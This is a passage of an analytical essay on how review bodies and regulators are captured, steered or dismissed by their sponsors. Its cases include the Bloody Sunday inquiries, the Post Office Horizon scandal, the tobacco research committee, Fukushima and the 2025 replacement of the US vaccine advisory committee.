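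The families' lawyers never saw the statements that soldiers had given to the military police and to government solicitors. According to *Report of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* (Saville, Hoyt and Toohey, 2010), these became public only in 1996, and Walsh found substantial inconsistencies and alterations in them. Widgery believed the soldiers largely because of how they performed as witnesses, so this is a serious problem for his conclusions. He wrote that they had withstood rigorous cross-examination "without contradicting themselves or each other", but the families' lawyers had to cross-examine them without the documents most likely to reveal a contradiction.

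Widgery was also readier to suspect the dead than to doubt the soldiers. He acknowledged that the Army had recovered none of the firearms or bombs that soldiers said they had seen in civilian hands, that no photograph clearly showed a civilian with one, and that eyewitnesses said each of the dead had been unarmed. Soldiers did report later finding nail bombs in one dead man's pockets. He accepted that nobody had proved that any of the casualties was handling a weapon when shot, but he left a "strong suspicion" over some of them. This suspicion rested partly on lead particles on their hands or clothes, which can come from firing a gun, though Widgery himself listed five other possible sources, including standing near someone else who fired.

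Widgery's choice of alternatives also favoured the soldiers. He reasoned that if they were wrong about having come under fire first, they must have joined in a "lying conspiracy" that cross-examination would have exposed. But Saville and colleagues concluded that an officer's unjustified shots over people's heads had probably led other soldiers to think that gunmen were attacking, and that they lost their self-control and fired without identifying a threat. They also concluded that many of the soldiers had knowingly given false accounts, but the shooting itself could have begun in error. Hailsham's original question, which offered a choice between random fire and self-defence, did not obviously allow for that answer.

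Widgery's summary understated some of his harshest findings. In the body of the report he concluded that soldiers had probably shot four men in a courtyard called Glenfada Park "without justification", and he rejected one soldier's explanation for 19 of his 22 shots. In the summary he wrote only that firing there "bordered on the reckless". In April 1972 the Governor of Northern Ireland privately complained that the summary did not match the findings, according to The Irish Times' *Former NI governor found Bloody Sunday report 'narrow' and 'confused'*. He was a senior British official with no obvious reason to side with the marchers.

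The most damaging document is a note in which Smith wrote that Widgery "will pile up the case against the deceased" but would not find with certainty that any of them was a gunman. The Irish Times' *Widgery 'did not pile up evidence against dead'* reports that Smith told the Saville Inquiry this had never been an objective. Walsh, a severe critic, argued that the note and Widgery's past as an Army officer together created an appearance of bias that was enough to disqualify the tribunal, though he did not allege deliberate bias.

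### What the comparison isolates

Two inquiries into the same event, under the same law and nearly the same terms of reference, reached opposite conclusions on the most important points. The wording of the terms therefore cannot explain the difference. Most of it must come from how the inquiries interpreted the terms, gathered evidence or weighed it, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed, because nearly everything else also differed between the two inquiries.

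Saville had evidence that Widgery could not have had, such as the later account of a former paratrooper known as Private 027. The Attorney General had also undertaken that prosecutors would not use witnesses' evidence against them, which may have made some witnesses franker. A finding against the soldiers was also much less awkward for the government in 2010 than it would have been in 1972. John Major, then Prime Minister, had written in 1992 that the victims should be regarded as innocent of the allegation that they were shot while handling weapons.

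Time also made Saville's job harder in some ways. Witnesses had died, and the Ministry of Defence had destroyed two rifles that might have been used on Bloody Sunday, even though it had forbidden this. Investigators blamed negligence, and a ballistics expert thought the rifles would have been useless as evidence.

New evidence only partly excuses Widgery, though. The march organisers' statements and the soldiers' first accounts existed in 1972, and the lawyers could have used them if they had been given the time or the documents. The Scarman inquiry can be used to test the argument that attitudes were simply different then. It reported two weeks before Widgery and took about ten times as long, and the Governor thought its report far clearer and more comprehensive than Widgery's.

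Saville did not settle whether Heath had influenced Widgery. He said at the start that his inquiry would not hear an appeal against Widgery's or investigate how Widgery had conducted it. Not all of his findings favoured the families. He found no evidence that either government had planned or encouraged unjustified killing, and he concluded that an IRA man had fired at soldiers, probably after they had wounded two civilians. If the inquiry had set out to please the families, it would probably have been harder on the politicians.

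### The tobacco companies' research committee

American tobacco companies steered research away from an unwelcome question for more than forty years. In December 1953, soon after an experiment in which cigarette tar caused skin tumours in mice, the heads of several companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The following month they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in newspaper advertisements across the country and promised to support research into all aspects of tobacco and health. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

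A scientific advisory board of outside researchers reviewed grant applications. The committee's first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who thought heredity played a large part in causing cancer.

The fullest official account of what followed is the 2006 judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a case the federal government brought under a racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

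Kessler found that the board's grants went largely to basic research on how diseases develop, and comparatively little to whether cigarettes cause them. Meanwhile, the companies cited the programme as evidence that the question was still open and that they were trying to answer it. Company lawyers also selected separate "special projects", which did not need the board's approval and helped produce evidence and expert witnesses that the companies could use in court.

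The judgment draws on internal documents of a kind that rarely survives in cases of suspected capture. In 1970 Helmut Wakeham, a senior Philip Morris scientist, wrote that the companies were interested in evidence contradicting the claim that smoking causes disease. In 1974 a Lorillard executive wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as public relations and litigation rather than for specific scientific goals. These memos provide the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

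The scientists on the board may well have been sincere, and much of the work they funded was sound. Basic research on cancer is also worth funding. The bias was in the choice of subject, so someone who checked the individual studies for bias might have found none. An outsider would have had to compare the list of grants with the companies' public promise to detect it.

Interested parties can steer research most effectively when no one else funds it. In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, relying mainly on studies that the tobacco companies had not funded. The companies could still encourage doubt among smokers afterwards, but they had failed to stop others from producing the evidence.

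### Who controls a British inquiry now

The two Bloody Sunday inquiries ran under a 1921 law that required both Houses of Parliament to vote for an inquiry into a stated subject. The Inquiries Act 2005 replaced that law and gave the decision to a minister, who must inform Parliament but does not need its approval. The same minister chooses the panel, sets the inquiry's terms of reference, and can close the inquiry early or limit what the public sees.

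The Act also discourages a chair from reading the terms broadly. An inquiry has no power to act outside its terms, and a minister who believes it is doing so can give notice and refuse to pay for that part of the work. A chair who followed Saville's example and looked into the months before an event might have to persuade the minister that those months were relevant.

Cost is the strongest argument for these powers. The government expected the Saville Inquiry to take two years and cost £11 million, according to McKittrick (2008). It took six times as long and cost about 17 times as much, and the UK Government's *Bloody Sunday Inquiry* attributes £32.6 million of the total to the Ministry of Defence's legal fees. The Justice Secretary called it a disaster "in terms of time and expense", as quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Bloody Sunday, human rights and the duty to investigate deaths* (2010).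 Ministers answer to Parliament for that money, so it is reasonable for them to have some control over how much an inquiry spends. A clear limit on an inquiry's subject can also help the victims, who may otherwise die before the report appears.

The argument from national security is weaker. Under the old law, state agencies could ask Saville's panel to keep sensitive documents secret, and it sometimes agreed. When the panel refused to give soldiers anonymity, the Court of Appeal overruled it. Judges could therefore protect secrets and lives without giving that power to a minister, whose own department might be under review.

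While the bill was before Parliament, Saville wrote to the government that letting ministers restrict public access would seriously damage an inquiry's independence, and that he would not serve on an inquiry subject to such a power. In 2014 a House of Lords committee recommended removing the power and requiring the chair's consent for changes to the terms of reference. Ministers still have the power, and they only need to consult the chair before changing the terms.

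More recent proposals have focused on other problems. In 2024 another Lords committee called for a permanent committee of both Houses to check whether governments carry out the recommendations they accept. The Hillsborough Law, which British lawmakers approved in 2026, requires public officials to be candid with inquiries. That duty might have given the families' lawyers the soldiers' first statements much sooner. Requiring the chair's consent would protect a chair who wanted a wide inquiry from a minister who did not, but it would have made little difference in 1972, because the chair himself wanted a narrow one.

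## What happens to bodies that report against those they assess?

A sponsor that has lost control of what a review body investigates can still dismiss the reviewers, disband the body, cut off its access to documents, publish an edited version of its findings or leave them unanswered. These actions may come too late to change the report, but other reviewers will see what happened and may write their own reports more cautiously.

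### The effect on other reviewers

The renewal formula given earlier depends on how likely reviewers think an adverse report is to lose them future work. They will probably overestimate that risk, because dismissals get more publicity than renewals. Suppose 100 reviewers report against their sponsors and five lose their positions. A colleague hears about all five, but about only ten of the 95 who kept theirs. Judging from those 15 cases, the colleague will put the risk at one in three, when it is one in 20.

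Suppose also that a favourable report always brings renewal, and that a reviewer exposed for a false one loses twice what the renewal is worth. Then, with no threats made, a reviewer who knows the true risk gains from lying only if fewer than 2.5% of false reports are exposed, while one who believes the risk is one in three gains if fewer than about 17% are.

This deterrent effect is hard to measure, because a report that reviewers softened looks much like one that was mild to begin with. Dismissed reviewers are also a misleading sample, since they were not deterred. The most direct evidence would be a reviewer's own account of holding back, and one of the investigators who examined the British Post Office's computer system has given such an account.

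### Second Sight and the Post Office

Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the Post Office, a state-owned company. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. The Post Office insisted for years that the system was reliable, but by 2021 it had accepted in the Court of Appeal that Horizon had contained about 30 bugs, errors and defects.

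In July 2012 a small group of MPs, with the Post Office's support, appointed the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. The Post Office paid the fees, and campaigners for the subpostmasters worried that the firm would say whatever the Post Office wanted. Ian Henderson, who did the work with Ron Warmington, later told the public inquiry into the scandal that the terms promised unrestricted access to documents, including confidential legal ones, and set no limit on the firm's work (Henderson, 2024, *First Witness Statement of Ian Rutherford Henderson*).

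That September a Fujitsu engineer told Henderson that Fujitsu staff could connect to a branch's terminal and make entries indistinguishable from the subpostmaster's own. This cast doubt on any conviction that relied on Horizon data. When Henderson raised it with two Post Office executives, they firmly told him he was mistaken. He remembers telling Warmington soon afterwards that pressing the point might well get the firm "sacked". The firm had not yet published anything, and he does not describe any threat by then. He decided to keep gathering evidence. He wrote his statement nearly 12 years later, without most of his old files, so his recollection needs some caution.

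In its interim report of 8 July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon, but it disclosed two faults that had affected 76 branches. The investigators expected a challenge, so they avoided expressing opinions and linked every significant point to a document. The report still alarmed Alice Perkins, who chaired the Post Office. In *Alice Perkins and Susan Crichton Meeting Note*, a private note of a conversation on 31 July, Perkins called the handling of the process "deeply flawed". She wanted to limit Second Sight to the 47 cases it already had, because new cases would make it harder to end the firm's involvement.

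The Post Office then cut back the access it had promised. During a mediation scheme for subpostmasters' complaints that began that summer, it removed or blacked out parts of case files, citing legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. It argued, as many companies' lawyers would have, that the scheme shared documents more widely than before, that lawsuits might follow, and that accountants did not need legal advice to work out why money was missing. But in its *Closing Submissions* to the inquiry, the Post Office concedes that the change was partly a reaction to the adverse findings and was inconsistent with the agreed terms. Henderson says that the acting head of legal also warned him that the Post Office would sue if he said anything that harmed it, and that he could not afford the legal fees.

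The Post Office's best defence is that Second Sight was slow and that some of its work was poor. Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired judge, chaired the working group that decided which complaints should go to mediation. According to the Post Office's *Project Sparrow Sub-committee Minutes 30 April 2014* (2014), he had challenged the quality of all three of the firm's case reports and asked for them to be rewritten. The same minutes add that it would be "difficult to dispense with" Second Sight until he judged it to be failing in its role. The sub-committee also agreed to plan for bringing the investigation of cases under the Post Office's control. The Post Office's *Minutes of a meeting of the Project Sparrow Sub-Committee of the Board* (2014) show that three weeks earlier the sub-committee had asked for a paper on options to support Second Sight or reduce its role. The public saw only a redacted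 version of these discussions until the BBC's *Post Office accused of cover-up over secret Horizon documents* revealed the full text.

In February 2015 the sub-committee backed a plan to offer mediation in nearly every case that had not led to a criminal conviction, which would leave the working group with nothing to decide. The Post Office's *Sparrow Sub-Committee Minutes 18 Feb 2015* (2015) also note the advantage of publishing the company's own report before Second Sight's next one. In a board paper of 2 March, *Project Sparrow*, MacLeod and Davies (2015) thought it "unlikely that we will be able to prevent the release" of Second Sight's draft to the working group. They feared a leak and preferred to announce the changes first. They proposed that Second Sight spend its notice period on individual cases instead of its report, and pointed out that its contract barred it from acting against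 the Post Office's interests for 15 months.

On 10 March 2015 the Post Office closed the working group and gave Second Sight a month's notice. People expected the firm's report the next day, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation*, though the Post Office said there was "absolutely no question of suppressing" it. *Second Sight Termination Notice* (MacLeod, 2015) gives no reason. In *Letter from Jane MacLeod to Sir Anthony Hooper*, MacLeod (2015) explained that the Post Office would now put forward every remaining case for mediation unless a court had already ruled on it.

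That explains why the Post Office no longer needed a group to choose cases for mediation, but not why it ended a wider investigation into what had gone wrong. The exception for court rulings also kept possible miscarriages of justice, which Henderson most wanted to examine, out of mediation. But the Post Office offered to keep paying Second Sight to help individual applicants, so it was not trying to get rid of the firm altogether.

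The documents support a finding of retaliation over access, which the Post Office has partly admitted, and show that it timed the dismissal to pre-empt an unwelcome report. They do not show that unwelcome findings were the only reason for the dismissal. Complaints about cost, speed and quality were on record a year earlier, and some came from an independent chair, Sir Anthony Hooper. But in *First Witness Statement of The Right Honourable Sir Anthony Hooper*, Hooper (2024) attributes the working group's failure solely to the Post Office's refusal to accept that Horizon could have caused the losses. The inquiry had published no findings on the dismissal by July 2026. That month its chair, Williams (2026), wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes of its report were some months from completion.

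Second Sight issued its report anyway on 9 April 2015, the day before its notice expired. It listed the documents it could not obtain, and said that in its opinion Fujitsu or the Post Office had been able to alter branch records without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In July the Post Office demanded that the firm hand over its confidential material and destroy all copies within seven days. Henderson returned about 34,000 documents but kept a list of them, which he later gave to the inquiry and the police.

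### David Nutt and the drugs advisory council

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises British ministers on how harmful drugs are and how strictly the law should treat them. On 30 October 2009 the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed its chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. Corbyn (2009) reports in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* that Johnson had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice and objected to public confusion between science and policy.

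Nutt was sacked over a lecture in which he described the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis as "relatively small". He also cited his own research, which ranked alcohol as more harmful than many illegal drugs, including all drugs in the least restricted legal class, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. The Home Office said a chair's role was to provide independent scientific advice and "not to lobby for changes in policy", The Independent reported.

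Ministers openly linked Nutt's dismissal to what he had said, so the dispute is over whether he had broken a reasonable rule. The case for such a rule is that if a chair campaigns for a policy, people may suspect that the council's next assessment was written to support it. But the lecture was largely about the relative harms of drugs, which was the council's subject, and it is hard to explain that evidence without implying that some drugs are in the wrong legal class.

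The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the finding. Nutt had kept his post when the government recently moved cannabis to a stricter class against the council's advice, and he kept it after giving the lecture in July 2009. Johnson dismissed him the day after the organisers published an edited version, according to the dates in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Open letter to the Home Secretary*. This was retaliation for disagreeing in public, and a future chair could reasonably conclude that it was safer to disagree in private. The policy under review was the government's own, so this was not capture by an industry.

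Two other members resigned in protest within a week of the dismissal, and the remaining 28 were due to meet to consider further action (Corbyn, 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*). The risk of such resignations gives a sponsor that needs unpaid scientists a reason not to dismiss them, but this protection is weaker if the sponsor can easily find replacements.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

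The US Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major computer security failures. Officials served on it alongside experts from private companies. In April 2024 the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its email service by hackers linked to China, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The board's industry members brought expertise, but a company under review might complain that competitors were judging it. One member, Chris Krebs, worked for the security company SentinelOne, according to Gizmodo.

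On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). He said he was "eliminating the misuse of resources" and ensuring that the department's work put national security first, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was then investigating how a group of hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Stopping that investigation partway through fits poorly with both of his stated reasons.

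The evidence for retaliation over the Microsoft report is nevertheless very weak. The order covered all of the department's advisory committees, including many that had never examined Microsoft, and it came nine months after the report, under a different president. The department told outgoing members that they could reapply. A much simpler explanation is that a new administration wanted its own appointees, although a sponsor could in principle dismiss everyone to disguise its real target.

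That explanation is compatible with a loss of independence. A former participant in two of the department's other committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the removals were purely political and would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear. That prediction, made two days after the order, is plausible even if nobody was punishing a particular finding, because anyone who accepts a seat now knows that the next administration may take it away.

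### Google's ethics council

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April. Time reported that the eight members were to advise on subjects such as facial recognition and bias in algorithms. One person declined the invitation within a week. Google staff and outside critics also objected to including Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* describes the dispute.

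Google said it closed the council because the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". This explanation is vague but fits the events. The council had produced no findings for Google to retaliate against, and the pressure to close it came from people who thought Google had chosen the wrong members.

The case is more informative about how easily a company can end a body that it created by announcement. Google ended its council in an editor's note at the top of the original blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google could have closed the council just as quickly if it had lasted long enough to criticise a product.

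### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has criticised aircraft makers, airlines and regulators for decades. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it a separate agency in the 1970s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* explains that an investigator inside the department would have a conflict of interest, because an accident may be partly the fault of the department's own rules or inspectors. The companies the NTSB investigates do not hire it and cannot dismiss it.

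The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to act on its findings, but they are hard to ignore. It publishes its recommendations, and the law requires the transport secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then publicly records whether it considers the response acceptable. Congress has also required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, to explain why it had not adopted the improvements the NTSB most wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. A British inquiry, by contrast, no longer exists by the time the government decides whether to reply.

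Public pressure of this kind can be unfair to a regulator. A committee of the National Academies found that critics of the FAA's inaction rarely consider the legal requirements it must meet before it can regulate. The committee wanted more harmony between the FAA and the NTSB but still endorsed the NTSB's independence. That independence does not fully protect the board's five members from the president, who removed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

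The most serious criticism concerns the "party system", under which the NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and other interested organisations help with its investigations. The Congressional Research Service noted concern about the NTSB's heavy reliance on experts whose employers have a stake in the result, and about industry lobbying over the wording of findings. Critics told Salon (1999) that the NTSB did not do enough to make companies disclose potentially incriminating information. The NTSB can demand documents, but it has to know what to ask for, and the manufacturer may be the only one that knows a damaging test result exists.

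The NTSB replies that it needs the help. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport. That is more than six per employee, counting staff who are not investigators. The engineers who designed an aircraft often understand it better than anyone the NTSB could hire. By law the FAA is always a party, but the NTSB decides who else may join and admits only organisations with relevant expertise. Company representatives help gather facts, while NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

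Defenders also argue that the parties' interests offset one another. An airline that faces blame for poor maintenance has a strong reason to point out a flaw in the engine, and the engine's maker has a strong reason to examine the airline's records. This works only when the parties have opposing interests and can see one another's evidence. If the companies would all prefer to blame a dead pilot, the pilots' union may be the only party to object, and passengers' families are not parties to the investigation.

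The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned the research institute RAND to examine the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts of interest may damage the integrity of an investigation, or at least appear to. It recommended strengthening the arrangement rather than abolishing it. Second Sight also depended on the organisation it was examining for documents and technical knowledge, but that organisation paid Second Sight's fees and could end its work with 30 days' notice. A manufacturer may mislead the NTSB, but it has no contract that it could cancel if the investigators found out.

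## How can one tell capture from honest agreement, error or a false accusation?

A report that clears a company is weak evidence that the company captured the panel, because a sound panel would often have cleared it too. Suppose one panel in five is captured, and that captured panels clear the assessed party 95% of the time and sound panels 70%. If 1,000 panels each report once, 190 captured panels and 560 sound ones will issue a clearance. The probability that a panel which cleared the party is captured is therefore

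190/(190 + 560) ≈ 25%.

One clearance has raised the probability of capture from 20% to 25%. Three independent clearances by the same panel raise it to about 38%. The probability passes 50% after five in a row and 95% after 15, which is more reports than most commissions write. Successive reports are also seldom independent. If all three rely on the same study, the second and third add very little evidence.

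An adverse report is much more informative. In this example, captured panels issue adverse reports 5% of the time and sound panels 30% of the time, so a single one cuts the probability of capture from 20% to 4%. A company that controlled a panel could exploit this by letting it criticise something minor.

A clearance is stronger evidence of capture when the case against the party was strong. If a sound panel would have cleared the party only 10% of the time, one clearance raises the probability of capture to 70%. But that 10% is a judgement about the merits, which are usually what is in dispute, so someone certain that a product is dangerous will see capture whenever a panel calls it safe.

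### Evidence that is harder to explain away

The most useful evidence of capture is the kind that investigators rarely find when a panel is sound, such as a company memo describing a plan to influence the panel. Suppose investigators find such a memo for 30% of captured panels, and something that misleadingly resembles one for 1% of sound panels. If the probability of capture was 20% beforehand, finding a memo raises it to 88%. The tobacco companies' memos about their research programme were such strong evidence because the grants matched the purposes that the executives had described.

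A memo is much weaker evidence of capture without matching conduct. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that the railroads captured the commission early on.

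A second review of the same events can reveal evidence that the first panel had but did not use, as Saville's inquiry did with Widgery's, but it usually cannot show why the first panel went wrong. Repeat measurements, such as the back-checks in Gujarat, are better at showing why, because a merely careless auditor should make some errors that hurt the client as well as some that help. Comparing members' votes with their financial stakes, as researchers did for the FDA's committees, requires far more votes than one panel casts.

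Honest error has many causes besides carelessness. Clive Briault, a former British financial regulator, wrote a chapter in *Making Good Financial Regulation* whose title gives "collective intellectual failure" as an alternative to capture. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people with nothing to gain made the same mistake at the time. If foreign regulators and unpaid academics also thought a product was safe, the panel probably went wrong for the same reasons they did. If they had warned the panel and it had read the warnings, simple error is less likely.

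### Do people diagnose capture too readily?

Part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is to establish what the industry itself did and intended. They think many scholars skip this part and infer intent from who benefited. Stigler even recommended this, writing that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

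The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that once large firms had complied with American limits on cotton dust in textile mills, they no longer wanted the limits changed. He inferred that they valued the expense of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. That may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supports it.

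Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-abolished agency that controlled entry to the airline business. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official said that such agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the airlines' own role "elusive". They compare a motive for capture to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him.

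Subtle capture may leave few documents, since a minister who picks a sympathetic chair need not write down why, and a company can threaten a lawsuit by telephone. On the figures used above, if memos turn up for only 30% of captured panels, finding none lowers the probability of capture from 20% to just 15%. Finding none is even weaker evidence when nobody has had the power to search.

Both sides can be right if the proof required depends on the action it would justify. Suppose a back-check would catch a captured panel's errors and would cost a tenth as much as the harm from those errors. It is worth ordering once the probability of capture exceeds 10%, and it can be ordered without accusing anyone. Dismissing the panel should take much stronger evidence, because a mistake would destroy a sound body and damage its members' reputations. Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard for scholars,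 and they accept that citizens and policymakers will nearly always have to act on inconclusive data.

Accusations of capture often rest on a list of members' ties, which is easy to misread. Mialon, Serodio and colleagues (2022), in *Conflicts of interest for members of the US 2020 dietary guidelines*, reported that 95% of the 20 experts who advised the US government on its dietary guidelines had conflicts of interest with food or drug companies. Kraak (2023), in *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service*, objected that Mialon and colleagues had counted these ties out of context, so readers could not judge how serious each one was. The objection is fair, but it does not show that the ties were harmless, and neither article establishes whether they changed the committee's advice. Accusers can have interests too, and one of Mialon's co-authors, Nina Teicholz, belonged to the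 Nutrition Coalition, which campaigns to change the guidelines.

### The Fukushima commission

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. That September the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law setting up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission to examine the causes of the accident and the emergency response. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations reported that the government and a private foundation ran parallel inquiries.

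The Diet sponsored the commission, so the commission did not report to the ministries it was examining. It could demand documents, and if somebody refused, it could ask the Diet to use its constitutional powers of investigation. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* lists the commission's ten members as two doctors, a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a diplomat, a businessperson, a journalist and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, made nine trips to nuclear plants and surveyed displaced residents and plant workers. It interviewed 1,167 people, according to Copeland Borough Council (2012), an English council that studied the report.

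The commission concluded in July 2012 that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'". It described the relationship between the industry and its regulators as regulatory capture, in which "the oversight of the industry by regulators effectively ceases" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2012). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

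This diagnosis was unusually well supported because the commission traced particular decisions. The executive summary of the report by the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission describes several:

- The agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cut off all its power. TEPCO did not prepare for this and the agency did not make it do so.
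- In the early 1990s officials considered whether plants should have to withstand a long loss of all power. They decided against it, and asked the power companies to write the justification.
- After the attacks of September 2001 the United States required its nuclear plants to prepare for such losses. The Japanese agency learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the companies.

The regulator had the relevant information, so ignorance cannot explain the first and third decisions. In the second, the companies drafted the argument for a weaker rule that suited them, which is close to the action and intent that Carpenter and Moss require. The commission also found that regulators and TEPCO's managers "deliberately postponed decisions" or made convenient ones, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

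Hindsight makes the case look somewhat stronger than it was. The commission knew which warning had come true, whereas a regulator receives many warnings of disasters, most of which never happen. But asking the companies to justify their own exemption would have been improper even if no tsunami had come. Some of the commission's other conclusions were less secure. It suggested that the earthquake might have damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived, but acknowledged that a full assessment could take years. The capture finding does not depend on whether that damage occurred.

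The commission's chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, added a cultural explanation in his foreword to the English edition. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and said its fundamental causes were in "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains people's behaviour, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

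Curtis was right, and the foreword also undercuts the finding of capture. If officials deferred to the power companies because Japanese people generally defer, the companies need not have done anything to cause this. Culture also doesn't explain why the Onagawa plant, run by another Japanese company, shut down safely even though it was closer to the epicentre. That was largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. The body of the report is much more convincing than the foreword because it gives dates for decisions and names the organisations involved. In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with a new regulator, which is one of the remedies Carpenter and Moss associate with strong capture.

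### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

A charge of capture can also help a sponsor take control of a panel. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive, and insurers must cover the ones it recommends. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article that day, Kennedy wrote that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it was "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He said it had never recommended against one. The health department added that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. That reason would apply equally to a committee with no conflicts of interest.

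A record of approvals proves little here, because the committee normally considers vaccines that the FDA has already found safe and effective, so a sound committee would recommend nearly all of them for at least some people. Kennedy's claim was also wrong, because in 2016 the committee advised against using a nasal-spray flu vaccine that season after it had worked poorly in earlier ones.

The charge about conflicts of interest was out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of the committee's members with a reported conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The figures cover only conflicts that members declared. *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (Smith, Hinman and Pickering, 2014) describes rigorous screening and reports that vaccine makers gave members no financial support,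 but it appeared in a journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency the committee advises. This evidence doesn't rule out cultural capture, but it does suggest that Kennedy could have dealt with the declared conflicts by removing one or two people.

Kennedy announced the first replacements two days after the dismissals. He also removed representatives of some medical organisations from the committee's working groups, calling such organisations "special interest groups". In June 2025 the new committee voted for makers to stop using the mercury-based preservative thimerosal in flu vaccines. In September it changed Covid vaccination from a routine recommendation to an individual decision. It also recommended against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s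 What to Know*). In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination of newborns an individual decision if the mother tests negative for the virus.

The government then bypassed the new committee as well. On 5 January 2026 it cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 on the recommendation of three senior health officials. Bypassing the committee was odd if the aim had been to get better independent advice from it.

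The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge found that the new appointments had probably violated the fair-balance requirement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, wrote that at most six of the 15 current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had historically taken about two years and included a wide call for candidates, but Kennedy had taken less than four months, even on the most generous view. The government argued that the members all had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy answered that people without expertise in vaccines "do not represent points of view within the relevant expert community".

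The order blocked 13 members from serving and suspended the three votes that the plaintiffs had challenged, on thimerosal, Covid and hepatitis B, along with the January cuts. The ruling is preliminary, and Murphy acknowledged that further evidence might show that some members had relevant expertise. He judged them partly by the committee's charter and its plan for a balanced membership, which are standards the government can change. In December 2025, revised federal rules dropped the requirement for committees to have a balance plan. Critics say a newer charter could help Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

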